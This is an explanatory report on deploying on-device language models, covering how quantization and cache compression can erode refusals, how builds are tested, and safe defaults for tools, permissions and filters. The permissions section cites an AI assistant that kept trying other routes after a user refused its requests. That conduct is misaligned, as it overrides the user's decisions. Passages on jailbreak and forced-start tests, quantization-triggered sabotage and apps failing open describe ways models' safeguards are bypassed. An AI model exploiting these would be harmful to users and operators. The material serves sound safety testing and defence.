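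Epoch has newer figures, but they cover open-weight models of any size, most of which matter less to someone choosing a tablet. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. In cyber skills, the gap was 6 to 7 months in October. AISI estimated the cyber gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The gap may be larger than public tests suggest, though. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

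A phone or tablet has much less memory than a gaming computer, so the models it can run lag further behind. Epoch's data include one model of about the right size, Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, from August 2025. On a test of difficult science questions it scored 61%, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then ten months old. On a broader test of knowledge and reasoning it scored 52%, close to Claude 2.1, which was 21 months old. Because a small model can be much further behind on one test than on another, a deployer needs results on the task the device will do.

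Because of the lag, a decision to run a model locally is also valid only for a limited time. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. If gaming computers keep trailing by 6 to 12 months, they could run models with similar skills between October 2026 and April 2027. Tablets would take longer. A deployer should therefore reassess capability whenever the build changes. For an app that uses a platform model, that means every time the operating system's maker replaces the model.

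### The five ratings

Capability is one of the five ratings. The others concern the product and the people who use it.

| Rating | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model helps a misuser no more than a web search would | It could help someone do serious damage that they couldn't otherwise do |
| Harm from one wrong answer | Someone wastes a few minutes | Someone gets hurt or suffers a loss they can't recover |
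| Actions | The model only writes text | It sends, buys, deletes or moves things without asking |
| Users | Adults who can check the answer | Children, or people who have to take the answer on trust |
| Longest time offline | A few days | Months, or for ever |

A model with a low capability rating can still be unsafe. It is less useful to a criminal but makes more mistakes, which count under the criterion of harm from a wrong answer.

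The risk estimate should use the longest time that any device is likely to spend offline, because an average understates the risk for the devices offline longest. If a tablet in the invented clinic fleet gives a wrong dose in one of every 10,000 answers on average, it has about a 3% chance of making that mistake in a normal week of 280 prompts. If its clinic loses connection for 90 days, the tablet answers 3,600 prompts and the chance rises to about 30%. During that time the operator can neither correct the model nor find out what happened.

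Adding the ratings into one score can mislead, because a low rating on one point often can't make up for a high rating on another. For example, a toy that only talks and knows very little may still be unsuitable for a small child. Huang and colleagues propose a single score for local models, which weighs accuracy, resistance to misuse and privacy against energy, memory and speed. This score could help deployers choose between builds once they have decided what the model will do, but it doesn't account for who will use the model or what a wrong answer could do to them.

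### Choosing an outcome

Before using the ratings, the deployer should ask whether the function is acceptable only if the owner can't remove the safeguards. If so, the weights shouldn't be on a device where the owner can reach them, and the function can run only on a supervised service, if at all.

If all five ratings are low, the function can run locally. The deployer still has to test the build, but doesn't need to see anyone's conversations.

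If a rating is high, the deployer should look for a limit that lowers it. An assistant that deletes files could ask the user first. A medical app could show the original text beside its summary so that a nurse can check the summary. If such limits reduce the risk enough, the function can run locally with them in place. An on-screen warning counts as a limit only if testing shows that people act on it.

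When limits aren't enough, the app may be able to send dangerous requests to a supervised service. This works only if the app can recognize those requests and the device is online when they arrive. Otherwise the deployer should leave the function out.

### Sending some requests to a supervised service

A hybrid app has a router, software that decides whether the local model or the cloud model answers each request. Many apps route for convenience, for instance when the phone has no local model. Routing for safety aims to send the riskiest requests to a model that someone supervises.

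A router that sends dose questions to the cloud will miss some of them. Suppose that one prompt in 20 in the hypothetical clinic fleet is a dose question, which makes 10,000 a day. If the router detects 95% of them, the local model still answers the other 500. A separate screen in the app for dose questions would be more dependable, because the app could send everything entered there to the cloud, although some nurses would still type dose questions into the box meant for notes.

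The app also needs a rule for when it is offline. If it falls back on the local model, the riskiest questions get the least supervision, and a user can choose the unsupervised model by switching off the network. For a question about a dose, the app could instead show the relevant page of a stored guideline without generating an answer.

Routing also reduces privacy. The requests that most need supervision are often the ones people most want to keep private, such as a question about a patient's overdose. The app should tell the nurse before it sends anything.

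Some systems split a model between the device and a server. The device does the first part of the calculation and sends the server the resulting numbers instead of the text. Huang and colleagues warn that an attacker may be able to reconstruct the original text from those numbers, so an operator shouldn't treat them as anonymous.

### Three products

The table applies the procedure to the invented clinic tablets, a hypothetical children's toy and a hypothetical note summarizer on an office worker's laptop.

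| Function | Whom the safeguards must withstand | Main concern | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic tablet: summarize notes | An honest fault | The summary leaves out or changes something important | Run locally with limits |
| Clinic tablet: answer dose questions | An honest fault | A wrong dose, and weeks before a correction arrives | Supervised service where the connection is steady; otherwise do not deploy |
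| Toy: open conversation | An honest fault and a confined user | A child who can't judge the answer | Do not deploy |
| Toy: choose a recorded story | An honest fault | The wrong story | Run locally |
| Laptop: summarize the owner's meeting notes | An honest fault | A mistake the owner can check | Run locally |

On the clinic tablets, the limits for summaries can be simple. The app shows the original note next to the summary and copies any doses directly from the note instead of letting the model rewrite them. Dose questions are harder because a nurse who asks one doesn't know the answer and may have nothing to check the model's answer against. The tablets connect only about once a week, so a supervised service would rarely be available and most of the clinics would have to use the stored guideline.

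A supervised cloud service is not clearly better for the toy. Kumma ran on one, and PIRG's testers still found its faults before OpenAI acted. A cloud service would also send a child's voice out of the home. A short test wouldn't be enough to show that the toy is safe, because the safeguards on two other toys weakened as conversations went on. A toy that listens to a child and picks one of 200 recorded stories avoids most of these problems, because adults have heard everything it can say.

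The laptop's owner may control the weights and could remove every safeguard, but this matters little here because the owner could download a similar model anyway and the deployment doesn't depend on those safeguards. The owner was at the meeting and will probably notice if the summary is wrong. If an update lets the summarizer email summaries to clients without asking, the owner may not see a mistake until a client does, so the deployer should rate the function again before shipping that update.

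## Testing the compressed model that will ship

Once a deployer decides that a function can run locally, someone has to test the model that will run it. Developers usually safety-test the original weights, but a tablet runs a quantized copy, which a third party may have made with a single command. The copy normally writes almost as well as the original, but it may not refuse the same requests.

### How rounding can change a refusal

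When quantization software rounds a model's weights, each group of them, often 32 or 64, shares a step size *s* and an offset *z*. The software replaces each weight *w* with:

*s* × round((*w* − *z*) ÷ *s*) + *z*

Four bits can represent 16 values, which gives 15 steps between the lowest and the highest. If the weights in a group run from −0.15 to 0.15, the step size is 0.30 ÷ 15 = 0.02, and rounding moves no weight by more than 0.01. One unusual weight makes the rounding coarser for the whole group. If the group also contains a weight of 0.60, the step size grows to 0.05 and any weight can move by up to 0.025.

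These small errors matter most when the model is almost evenly split between two options. A model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a score. After a harmful request, the first word of a refusal may score only slightly higher than the first word of a helpful answer, and rounding can reverse the order. Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so a reply that starts as a helpful answer tends to continue as one. Kaya (2026) explains in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of a reply.

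The usual quality checks can easily miss this. Perplexity, a common one, measures how well a model predicts a sample of text (lower is better). It averages over thousands of tokens, hardly any of which come at the start of a reply to a harmful request.

### Weight formats and the memory cache

Descriptions of quantized models often mention GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ. GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a free program that runs language models on ordinary computers. GGUF files come in several levels of precision, and the digit in a name like Q4_K_M gives the approximate number of bits per weight, though Q4_K_M averages about 5 bits in the models Kaya tested. AWQ and GPTQ are methods for choosing the rounded values. Both run sample text through the model first and use the results to limit the damage from rounding. Two 4-bit copies of the same model can therefore contain quite different errors.

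Some runtimes also quantize the model's cache of keys and values, which are intermediate results stored for every token so far to avoid recalculating them. This cache grows with the length of the conversation, so storing it at lower precision saves memory.

Weight quantization happens once, when someone makes the model file, but cache quantization happens on the device during every conversation. A setting usually controls it. Two tablets with identical weight files can behave differently if only one of them compresses its cache, so a tester needs to know the settings as well as the file.

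### Copies that kept their quality but refused less

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether checking that a compressed copy still writes well is enough to show that it is still safe. The study covered 51 combinations of model and format, from six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. For each combination, Kadadekar compared the copy's refusal rate and the quality of its ordinary answers with those of the original, or of the most precise copy available.

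In nine of the 51 combinations, quality held steady or improved while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 points. The rate fell most in a GPTQ-compressed copy of Llama 3.2 1B, whose score on a standard measure of text quality rose by 8 points. Someone who looked only at that score would have preferred the copy to the original.

| Format | Copies tested | Kept quality but refused much less | Largest change in refusals, as scored by an AI judge |
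|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 points |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 points |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 points |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 16.4 points |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 56.8 points |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 51.4 points |

(The six remaining combinations are the baselines. The falls of 12 to 68 points come from a separate refusal score, so they don't match the last column exactly.)

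Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies were among the nine. None of the six Q4_K_M copies was, although Kadadekar still rejected one of them after further safety checks. A different quality measure wouldn't have helped. The study compared 36 pairs of quality and safety measures, and in every pair the two rose together for some models and moved in opposite directions for others.

Kadadekar also looked for a warning sign that takes less work to check. Measurements taken inside the models did little to separate the dangerous copies from the others. A score based on changes in the wording of refusals did better, flagging all nine dangerous copies, plus one that narrowly missed the definition of dangerous, and clearing 23 of the 45 compressed copies. But Kadadekar calibrated the score on those same 45 copies, so it may work less well on others.

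### Copies that changed in opposite directions

Kaya found a more complicated pattern in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, about the size that suits a clinic tablet. The study gave each prompt to the original model and a 4-bit copy and compared their replies, using an 8-bit copy as a control.

The 8-bit copies predicted text almost exactly as well as the originals, but most of their replies were worded differently. A second language model labelled each reply as harmful or not, and its labels for the original's reply and the copy's reply differed on 3% to 10% of the prompts. The changes in the two directions nearly cancelled out, so the overall rate of harmful replies stayed about the same. Finding a few prompts that the original refused and the copy answered therefore doesn't show that quantization made the model less safe, and the net change in the rate of harmful replies is much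 better evidence.

Kaya used two kinds of test. In the forced start, the model received a harmful request along with the opening words of a compliant reply, and had to continue that reply. This shows how easily a refusal can be overcome. In the other test, the model received jailbreak prompts, which people write to get past a model's safeguards, and wrote its own reply from the start.

| Model | Change in harmful replies after a forced start | Change in compliance with jailbreak prompts |
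|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 points | −2.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 points | −10.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 points | +3.8 points |

Only two of these changes were statistically significant. The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B continued harmful replies more often than the original, and the 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreak prompts.

The Llama copy also refused more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it hadn't simply become safer. Its refusal rate on these requests was 5.7 percentage points higher than the original's 9.5%, a large increase, though the comparison was exploratory. On a clinic tablet, a change like this could mean that a nurse who words a legitimate question oddly gets no answer.

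The study also tested Q4_K_M copies of the two models that had shifted, and neither showed a clear change.

### Separating the rounding error from its size

These shifts could have two explanations. Refusal might be fragile, so that any change to the weights as large as 4-bit rounding pushes a given model in the same direction. Or the direction might depend on the exact pattern of rounding errors. If the first explanation were right, a tester could measure a model's tendency once and assume it holds for every 4-bit copy.

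Kaya separated the two with matched perturbations, which are artificial errors of the same size as the real ones. The method subtracted the original weights from the quantized weights to get the rounding error, then added an altered version of that error to the original weights. Three versions shuffled the errors within each group of 64 weights, and three replaced them with random noise of equal size. Another reversed the sign of every error, so a weight that rounding had raised by 0.01 was lowered by 0.01 instead.

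The six random versions changed compliance by an average of +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B. Reversing the errors moved each model's compliance in the opposite direction from its real copy, by −3.0 points for Qwen2.5-3B and +3.7 for Llama-3.2-3B, although neither result was significant alone. Scaling the real error produced a steady trend. Half the error cut Llama-3.2-3B's compliance by 5.8 points, the full error by about 10, and double the error by 17.8.

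The direction of each shift therefore seems to depend on the particular rounding errors. This conclusion rests on only two models and six random versions of each, and the versions varied a good deal. For Llama-3.2-3B, they ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points, and the three shuffled ones averaged almost half the real shift.

The half-size error was already enough to shift the model's behaviour, but it changed the model's ability to predict text so little that a perplexity check would probably miss it. Neither the number of bits nor the loss of quality predicted which copies would behave differently.

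### Why the two studies disagree

Kaya and Kadadekar both tested Llama 3.2 3B but got different results. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies had refusal rates 21 to 23 percentage points below the baseline. Kaya's AWQ copy showed no clear change, and the GPTQ copy complied with jailbreak prompts slightly less often, by 5.2 percentage points.

This is less surprising if the exact rounding errors matter, because the two studies used different files with the same method names, and a different program or sample text produces different errors. Kadadekar's refusal tests also used plain harmful requests, while Kaya's used jailbreaks, and the Qwen2.5-3B results show that the same copy can change on one kind of test but not on another. Running both sets of files on the same prompts would show how much each difference contributed.

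The studies agree that Q4_K_M copies changed little, so that format is a sensible one to try first. *Silent Alarm* (2026) also cites earlier evidence that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserves or even improves a model's trustworthiness. But a format's good record can't replace a test, because nothing Kaya measured predicted which copies would change.

### Compressed caches

In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) compressed only the KV cache, leaving the weights unchanged. They tested 11 models and counted how many previously refused requests the models complied with after compression.

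With a 4-bit cache, Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.8% of its refusals, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% and Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90.3%. Gemma-2-9B largely kept its refusals at 3 bits but lost 91.8% of them at 2 bits. A perplexity check would have caught the damage to Qwen, whose predictions also collapsed, but would probably have missed the damage to Mistral, whose perplexity rose by only 3%.

Even an 8-bit cache can make a model refuse less often. Qwen lost 30.3% of its refusals with one common 8-bit number format and 7.1% with another, but only 0.2% with evenly spaced 8-bit rounding. A tester who uses an 8-bit copy of the model as a control should therefore leave its cache uncompressed.

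These percentages count only refusals that disappeared, not new refusals. Some of the smaller losses may be the ordinary reshuffling that Kaya saw in 8-bit copies, but reshuffling can't explain a 90% loss.

### Stereotyped answers

Quantization can change behaviours other than refusals. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, gave three models 12,148 questions about people of different ages, races, religions and so on. None contained enough information to answer, so the right response was always that the answer was unknown. They ran every question five times and picked out those on which the unquantized model never gave the stereotyped answer.

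At 8 bits, 0.1% to 0.9% of those questions drew a stereotyped answer at least once. The share was 2.2% to 5.6% at 4 bits and 6% to 21% at 3 bits. These figures also count changes in only one direction, but the 8-bit results give a rough idea of how many changes come from chance, and the 4-bit results are well above that. Perplexity rose by 2.8% to 10.5% at 4 bits.

The three models also answered "unknown" less often after compression, with the average share falling from 76% in the originals to 63% at 3 bits. That could affect a clinic assistant even where no stereotype is involved, because it sometimes has to report that a note doesn't mention allergies. A test set for the clinic tablets should include notes with missing information.

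Kaya found a stranger fault in a copy of Qwen2.5-3B compressed to a different 4-bit format. In about one reply in ten, the copy ran past the end of its answer and generated the user's next message. No other copy in the study did this.

### What repair can achieve

Researchers have tried to repair safety behaviour at several stages. *Q-resafe* (2025) patches a model after quantization. *Q-realign* (2026) repairs it during quantization by choosing rounding settings that keep the model's internal responses to harmful prompts distinct from its responses to harmless ones.

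*Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes another method applied during quantization. It adjusts the model so that the compressed copy's answers are close to those of the original after safety training and unlike those of the version from before it. On a safety benchmark, the original Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.6. The best standard 4-bit method lowered the score to 57.5, while this method reached 60.1, recovering about half of the loss. The benchmark mostly tests what a model knows about safety rather than whether it declines harmful requests. Wee and colleagues also compressed the model's intermediate calculations along with its weights, and they haven't yet validated the method on weight-only formats such as AWQ.

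Repairs to the cache have worked better in some models. Xu and colleagues kept the cache for Qwen-2.5-7B's first two layers at 16 bits and compressed the rest. This reduced the loss of refusals from 90.3% to 1.9% and used 7% more cache memory. Across the eight models with substantial losses, their repairs recovered 52% to 98% of the loss. The increase in memory can be much larger for a small model, such as Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, which needed 47% more cache memory.

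A repaired copy is a new build with its own errors, so it needs the same test as any other.

### Running both builds on the same prompts

A product's operator can usually get the model's original weights and compare the compressed copy with the original directly. The original may not fit on the tablet, but it can run on a larger computer. Kaya's whole study took about 108 hours on one Apple computer with 16 GB of memory. For the comparison, the shipped build should run on the tablet itself, with its own runtime, template and cache settings.

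Everything else should match. Even the date can matter, because Llama's prompt template inserts the current one. If the tester runs the original and the copy on different days without fixing the date, their prompts will differ slightly.

Random sampling also causes differences. With ordinary sampling on, two runs of the same original weights received different labels on 15% to 19% of prompts. A tester can turn sampling off for the main comparison, as Kaya did, and then repeat the comparison several times at the settings users will have.

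The prompts should include both harmful and harmless requests, because otherwise a copy that refused everything would get a perfect score. Some of the harmless prompts should sound dangerous, such as a nurse asking how much paracetamol would poison a toddler. The same method works for ordinary mistakes. For example, a clinician could compare summaries of 400 invented patient notes from both builds and count how many leave out an allergy.

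An app maker that uses a platform model normally can't get the uncompressed original, so it can measure the absolute rates of the build on the phone but not how compression changed them. The published studies also provide little evidence about such models. Kaya didn't cover models trained with rounding included, as Apple's are.

Testing the compressed model also guards against sabotage, because researchers have shown that someone can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once quantized.

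### Counting the changes

Kaya's jailbreak test of Llama-3.2-3B shows how to do the arithmetic. Each of 400 prompts went to the original and to the 4-bit copy. The original complied with 180 (45.0%) and the copy with 139 (34.8%). Behind those totals, 54 prompts changed from compliance to refusal and 13 changed from refusal to compliance. The other 333 kept the same label. The net change is:

(54 − 13) ÷ 400 = 10.25%, or 10.3 points after rounding

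If quantization had no overall effect, each of the 67 changed prompts would be equally likely to change in either direction. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 54 to 13 would then be about 1 in 2 million.

The tester also needs to know how precise the estimate is. For *n* prompts, with *b* changes one way and *c* the other, the standard error is approximately:

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n*

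The standard error here is 2.0 points. A 95% interval extends about twice that far on each side of the estimate, from 6.4 to 14.1 points. Kaya used a different method and got 6.2 to 14.0.

Using the same prompts for both builds makes the test much more precise. If the original and the copy had each answered a different set of 400 prompts, with the same resulting rates, the interval would have been about 3.5 to 17 points, because some of the difference might have come from one set being harder.

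### Checking the labels

Labelling errors can be as large as the effect a tester is looking for. Kaya's AI judge agreed with human labels on 78% to 90% of replies, depending on the model. For Qwen2.5-3B after a forced start, the judge labelled 21% of replies harmful, while humans labelled 38% harmful. Much of the disagreement came from replies that the test had cut off at 128 tokens. The judge tended to label a reply harmful only if harmful content had already appeared, while humans also counted replies that had clearly begun to provide it.

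The judge put the increase in harmful replies at 6.2 points and the human labels put it at 19.4. Both found an increase, but they might lead an operator to quite different decisions. (The human labels all came from Kaya, so there was no second person to check them.)

Keyword matching costs less than using an AI judge to identify refusals, but it is less reliable. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, tested compressed models on 100 harmful prompts and counted any reply containing words such as "sorry", "illegal" or "dangerous" as a refusal. A reply that warned the user something was dangerous and then explained how to do it would have counted as a refusal. Kadadekar found one copy of a model on which keyword matching and an AI judge differed by 65 percentage points on the refusal rate.

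The results from Li and colleagues also show why a tester should count changes in both directions. They reported that the 4-bit version of Phi-3.5-mini answered 10% of the prompts after the original had refused them, and that 22% of its labels changed in total. If both figures are shares of the same 100 prompts, the other 12% changed towards refusal, so the 4-bit version refused slightly more often than the original. On the same assumption, only one of their six models refused less often at 4 bits than before compression.

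People can label only the pairs of replies on which the judge's two labels differ, plus a random sample of the rest. The sample is needed because the judge may have made the same mistake on both replies. The sample shouldn't be too small, though. Kaya read 25 of the 393 Qwen2.5-3B pairs in which the judge had found no harm, so each stood for about 16 pairs, and one different label could move the result by nearly 3 points. This is partly why the human estimate of 19.4 points has a wide interval, from 6 to 33.

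### Testing every language

A build that passes in English may still fail in another language. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that models decline fewer harmful requests in languages with little training text, while still answering harmless ones. But *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that 22 of 61 closed-model configurations, tested in ten languages, were more vulnerable in English than in the languages with little training text.

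Neither study tested quantization, and Kadadekar used no prompts in other languages, so it's unclear whether compression affects some languages more than others. If staff in the hypothetical clinic fleet write in three languages, the operator should run the harmful and harmless sets in all three and judge the results for each language separately. Fluent speakers should check the translations and some of the replies.

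### Setting the pass mark before the test

The operator should write down what counts as a pass before seeing any results, since it is easy to find reasons to accept a build that is ready to ship. For the hypothetical clinic fleet, the rule might have three parts:

- On harmful prompts, the 95% interval must rule out a fall of 5 points or more in the refusal rate.
- On harmless prompts, it must rule out a rise of 5 points or more in refusals.
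- The shipped build must also meet a minimum refusal rate of its own, whatever the original does.

The last part is needed because a faithful copy of a poor model would pass the other two. The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45% of Kaya's jailbreak prompts, although some of the prompts were mild.

Suppose the operator tests 400 harmful prompts, and the response changes from refusal to compliance on 30 of them and from compliance to refusal on 24. The refusal rate has fallen by 6 ÷ 400 = 1.5 points. The interval runs from a rise of 2.1 points to a fall of 5.1, so the build doesn't pass. With 800 prompts and changes in the same proportions, the interval would run from a rise of 1.0 to a fall of 4.0, and the build would pass.

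The operator should also choose the number of prompts in advance, because adding more until a build passes would defeat the purpose of the rule. The 8-bit control can help with this choice by showing roughly how many labels change when nothing important has changed. A 4-bit copy will probably change more labels, and in Kaya's forced-start tests it changed about twice as many. If the control's refusal rate also moves by several points, the tester should check for a fault in the test, such as a mismatched template, before attributing the change to the 4-bit copy.

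When a build fails, the simplest remedy is often to use more bits per weight. At 8.5 bits, the clinic model would take up about 3.2 GB instead of 1.7 GB, which is more than some tablets can spare. The operator could also try another format, a repair method or another model.

When an operator tries several builds, the one that scores best may have done so partly by luck. On Kaya's first 200 jailbreak prompts, the 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B appeared to comply 10 percentage points more often than the original. On 400 new prompts, the difference shrank to 3.8 points and was no longer significant. The operator should therefore use one set of prompts to choose between builds and keep an unused set for the final test. The result applies only to the build tested, so the operator needs to repeat the comparison after every update and on a sample of devices in use.

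## Setting defaults for a device nobody is watching

A build that passes its tests will still give some bad answers, and on an offline device the maker won't see them. The maker can limit the damage beforehand by choosing safe default settings, which stay in place until somebody changes them. For example, if a tablet has no way to send messages, its model's bad answers can't be sent to anyone as messages.

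### Narrowing the task

Limiting what users can ask for lets the maker test a larger share of the possible requests. Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), a talk for app developers, favours a list of built-in prompts over free typing because the app's maker then controls every word the model receives. It also warns developers not to rely on Apple's 3-billion-parameter model for facts, arithmetic or code. In one example, the model was asked for ten popular bagel flavours and wrongly described the plain bagel as having many toppings.

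The tablets in the hypothetical clinic could replace the chat box with buttons such as "Summarize this note" and "Find a guideline." This would stop most requests that nobody planned for, including some useful ones, such as a nurse asking for help wording a letter to a patient. Nurses could still get around the buttons by typing a question into a note and pressing "Summarize this note."

An app that uses a platform model must also follow the operating system maker's rules. The main ones are in Google's *ML Kit GenAI API Additional Terms of Service* (2025), Microsoft's *Phi Silica transparency note* and Apple's developer licence. Apple also expanded its store rules on child safety in June 2026, according to ConductAtlas' change-tracking page *Apple App Store Review Guidelines* (2026).

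| Platform maker | Medical use | Children | Safety filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Forbids clinical practice and medical advice | Forbids apps that under-18s are likely to use | Forbids attempts to bypass them |
| Microsoft | Advises meaningful human review | Advises stricter filter settings | Strongly recommends keeping them on |
| Apple | Requires apps to follow medical regulations | Requires age-appropriate experiences | Requires "reasonable guardrails" |

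Google's terms rule out Gemini Nano for both the clinic tablets and the toy. An operator that ships Gemma 4 as a product model works under the Apache licence and has to set its own limits. Apple's licence forbids developers from using Apple software or services for identifiable health information without written permission. Read literally, this covers a patient's notes, so a clinic operator should ask Apple before using Apple's model to summarize them.

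### Fixing the form of the answer

An app can make the model fill in a form instead of writing freely, which Apple calls guided generation. The developer defines the fields, such as "reason for visit", "medicines" and "next appointment", and the model can return only those. This stops it from adding a paragraph of advice that nobody requested.

However, a model filling in a form can still put the wrong drug under "medicines", and it may invent an entry if a field can't be left empty. Each field should therefore accept "not recorded". Testers should check that the model uses this option, because the compressed models that Rath and Maliakkal tested answered "unknown" less often than the originals.

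A stricter method is to have the model choose from approved material instead of writing its own. In *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, the developer of a sports app asks whether the model should return only a player's ID number, leaving the app to display the stored facts. Similarly, the model on a clinic tablet could pick a page of the guideline, which the app would show exactly as clinicians wrote it. This prevents the model from writing a wrong dose, though it may still pick the wrong page. The tablet also can't help with subjects that have no page, and somebody must keep the pages current.

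### Tools and permissions

A tool is a function the model can call, such as one that sends a message or unlocks a door. Each tool adds a way for the model's mistakes to cause harm, so the safest default is to include only those the task needs. The note summarizer needs to read the note on the screen, but it doesn't need to open other patients' notes or change anything. If it can't edit the record, nurses have to copy each summary in themselves.

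Checking tools one at a time can miss dangerous combinations. An assistant allowed to read records and send messages can send a record to the wrong person without exceeding either permission. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also describe AI assistants that stayed within their permissions but went beyond what the user intended. One practitioner refused several of the assistant's requests and then watched it try another route. An app can prevent this by treating a refusal as the end of the task.

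A sandbox provides firmer protection by isolating the model's tools from the rest of the device. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out that each new capability needs its own configuration, so a sandbox also takes upkeep. Developers in a hurry may give the tools more access than they need.

In *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions*, Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026) surveyed the security of voice assistants that control physical things in homes, vehicles and robots. They stress that recognizing a command correctly doesn't establish who gave it, whether the speaker was addressing the device, or whether that person had the authority to give it. For example, an assistant could correctly recognize "unlock the door" when the words came from a television.

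Permission can also depend on circumstances. A car might open its boot on request when parked and refuse when moving. Ordinary software should enforce this by reading the car's speed, so the rule holds even if the model misunderstands. An assistant's memory also needs limits, because a false statement stored today may affect what it does next week. Wang and colleagues list containing and recovering from a wrong action among the field's unresolved problems, which is a good reason to leave out irreversible physical actions.

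### Asking before acting

Many products ask the user to approve an action first. This gives much less protection than it seems to, because people get used to approving.

The best measurements come from Claude Code, an Anthropic assistant that runs commands on programmers' computers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced an ordinary request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command.

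Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. About 17% refused early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers caught only six that it let through.

Anthropic was promoting the classifier, and the testers had none of their own files at risk, so people may be more careful on their own machines. The classifier's result also may not carry over to the much smaller guard models that fit on a tablet. But records of real accidents give some support to the finding about people. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of damage to files by AI assistants and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the assistant to proceed without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do. (Some reports involved both.)

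People seem to consider larger and rarer decisions more carefully. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, although some probably just want a different plan. A clinic tablet should therefore ask for confirmation only before actions that nobody can undo. It should also state the effect of the action, because "Permanently delete 14 notes" is clearer than "Allow file operation?"

The confirmation screen should also mention relevant earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a screen that links an action to the assistant's previous actions and shows their combined consequence. The user should confirm a physical action by pressing a button on the device, because a spoken "yes" could come from the television.

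Some actions need no confirmation if the device makes them reversible. It can keep deleted notes in a bin for 30 days and hold an outgoing message for a minute before sending it. If an action does need confirmation and nobody is present to give it, the device should not act. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes this default for unattended runs of Claude Code, where Claude Code denies any action that needs approval unless the owner has approved it in advance.

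### Limits on rate and session length

Google limits how much each Android app can use Gemini Nano. An app gets an error if it sends too many requests in a short time or exceeds a longer-term quota for battery use. The model also works only while the app is open on screen. This prevents an app from generating thousands of messages in the background, but it rules out harmless overnight jobs too.

Rate limits mostly just delay a determined user. Someone limited to ten attempts a day can still make 100 in ten days. A clinic might also hit a daily limit during an outbreak, when it most needs the tablet.

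Counting blocked prompts causes less trouble for ordinary users. After three blocked prompts in a row, the app could switch from free typing to its built-in buttons. The app should save the count so that a user can't clear it by restarting.

Shorter sessions help when safeguards weaken during a long conversation, as they did on two of the toys that PIRG tested. A ten-minute limit might have prevented this, though it would have left some stories unfinished. The toy also has to erase the conversation when it reaches the limit, or it may resume with its safeguards still weakened. On the clinic tablets, starting a new conversation for each patient would also keep one patient's details out of another's summary.

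### Filters for children and people in crisis

Windows filters Phi Silica's prompts and answers by default for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and app makers can choose how strict the filters are (Microsoft, *Content moderation*). A device that children may use should start on the strictest settings and require an adult's passcode to loosen them. Asking the user's age protects fewer children, because a child can lie or pick up a parent's tablet.

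Strict filters also block a lot of harmless material. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, another thread on Apple's forum, a developer building an offline camping assistant reported that Apple's filters rejected more than half of the prompts, including questions about purifying water. Another developer found that a test version of the software refused to name the capital of France but answered the same question about Gondor. These complaints don't measure how often the filters make such mistakes. An Apple employee in the thread acknowledged the false positives and suggested a more permissive setting for summarizing text, and Apple has since adjusted the filters.

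A clinic would probably need that kind of setting because its notes describe wounds, overdoses and assaults, which filters screen for. But the operator should loosen the tablet's filter only for summaries.

The worst false positive may be blocking a message from someone asking for help. Someone who types "I've taken all my tablets" could trigger the self-harm filter and get only an error message. In its talk, Apple tells developers to explain when an app can't process a request and to offer alternatives. For self-harm, the alternative should be a help screen written in advance. Because filters also miss some of these messages, the device should have a help button that is always visible and doesn't depend on the model.

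### When a safeguard fails to load

A filter can fail because its file is damaged, the device runs out of memory, or an update stops halfway. The app can then fail open and let the model answer unfiltered, fail closed and give no answer, or switch to a reduced mode that offers only functions that are safe without the filter.

Apps can fail open by accident. One developer in Apple's thread considered catching the filter's error and passing the request to a different, downloaded model. If that model had no filter, it would receive exactly the requests that Apple's filter had rejected.

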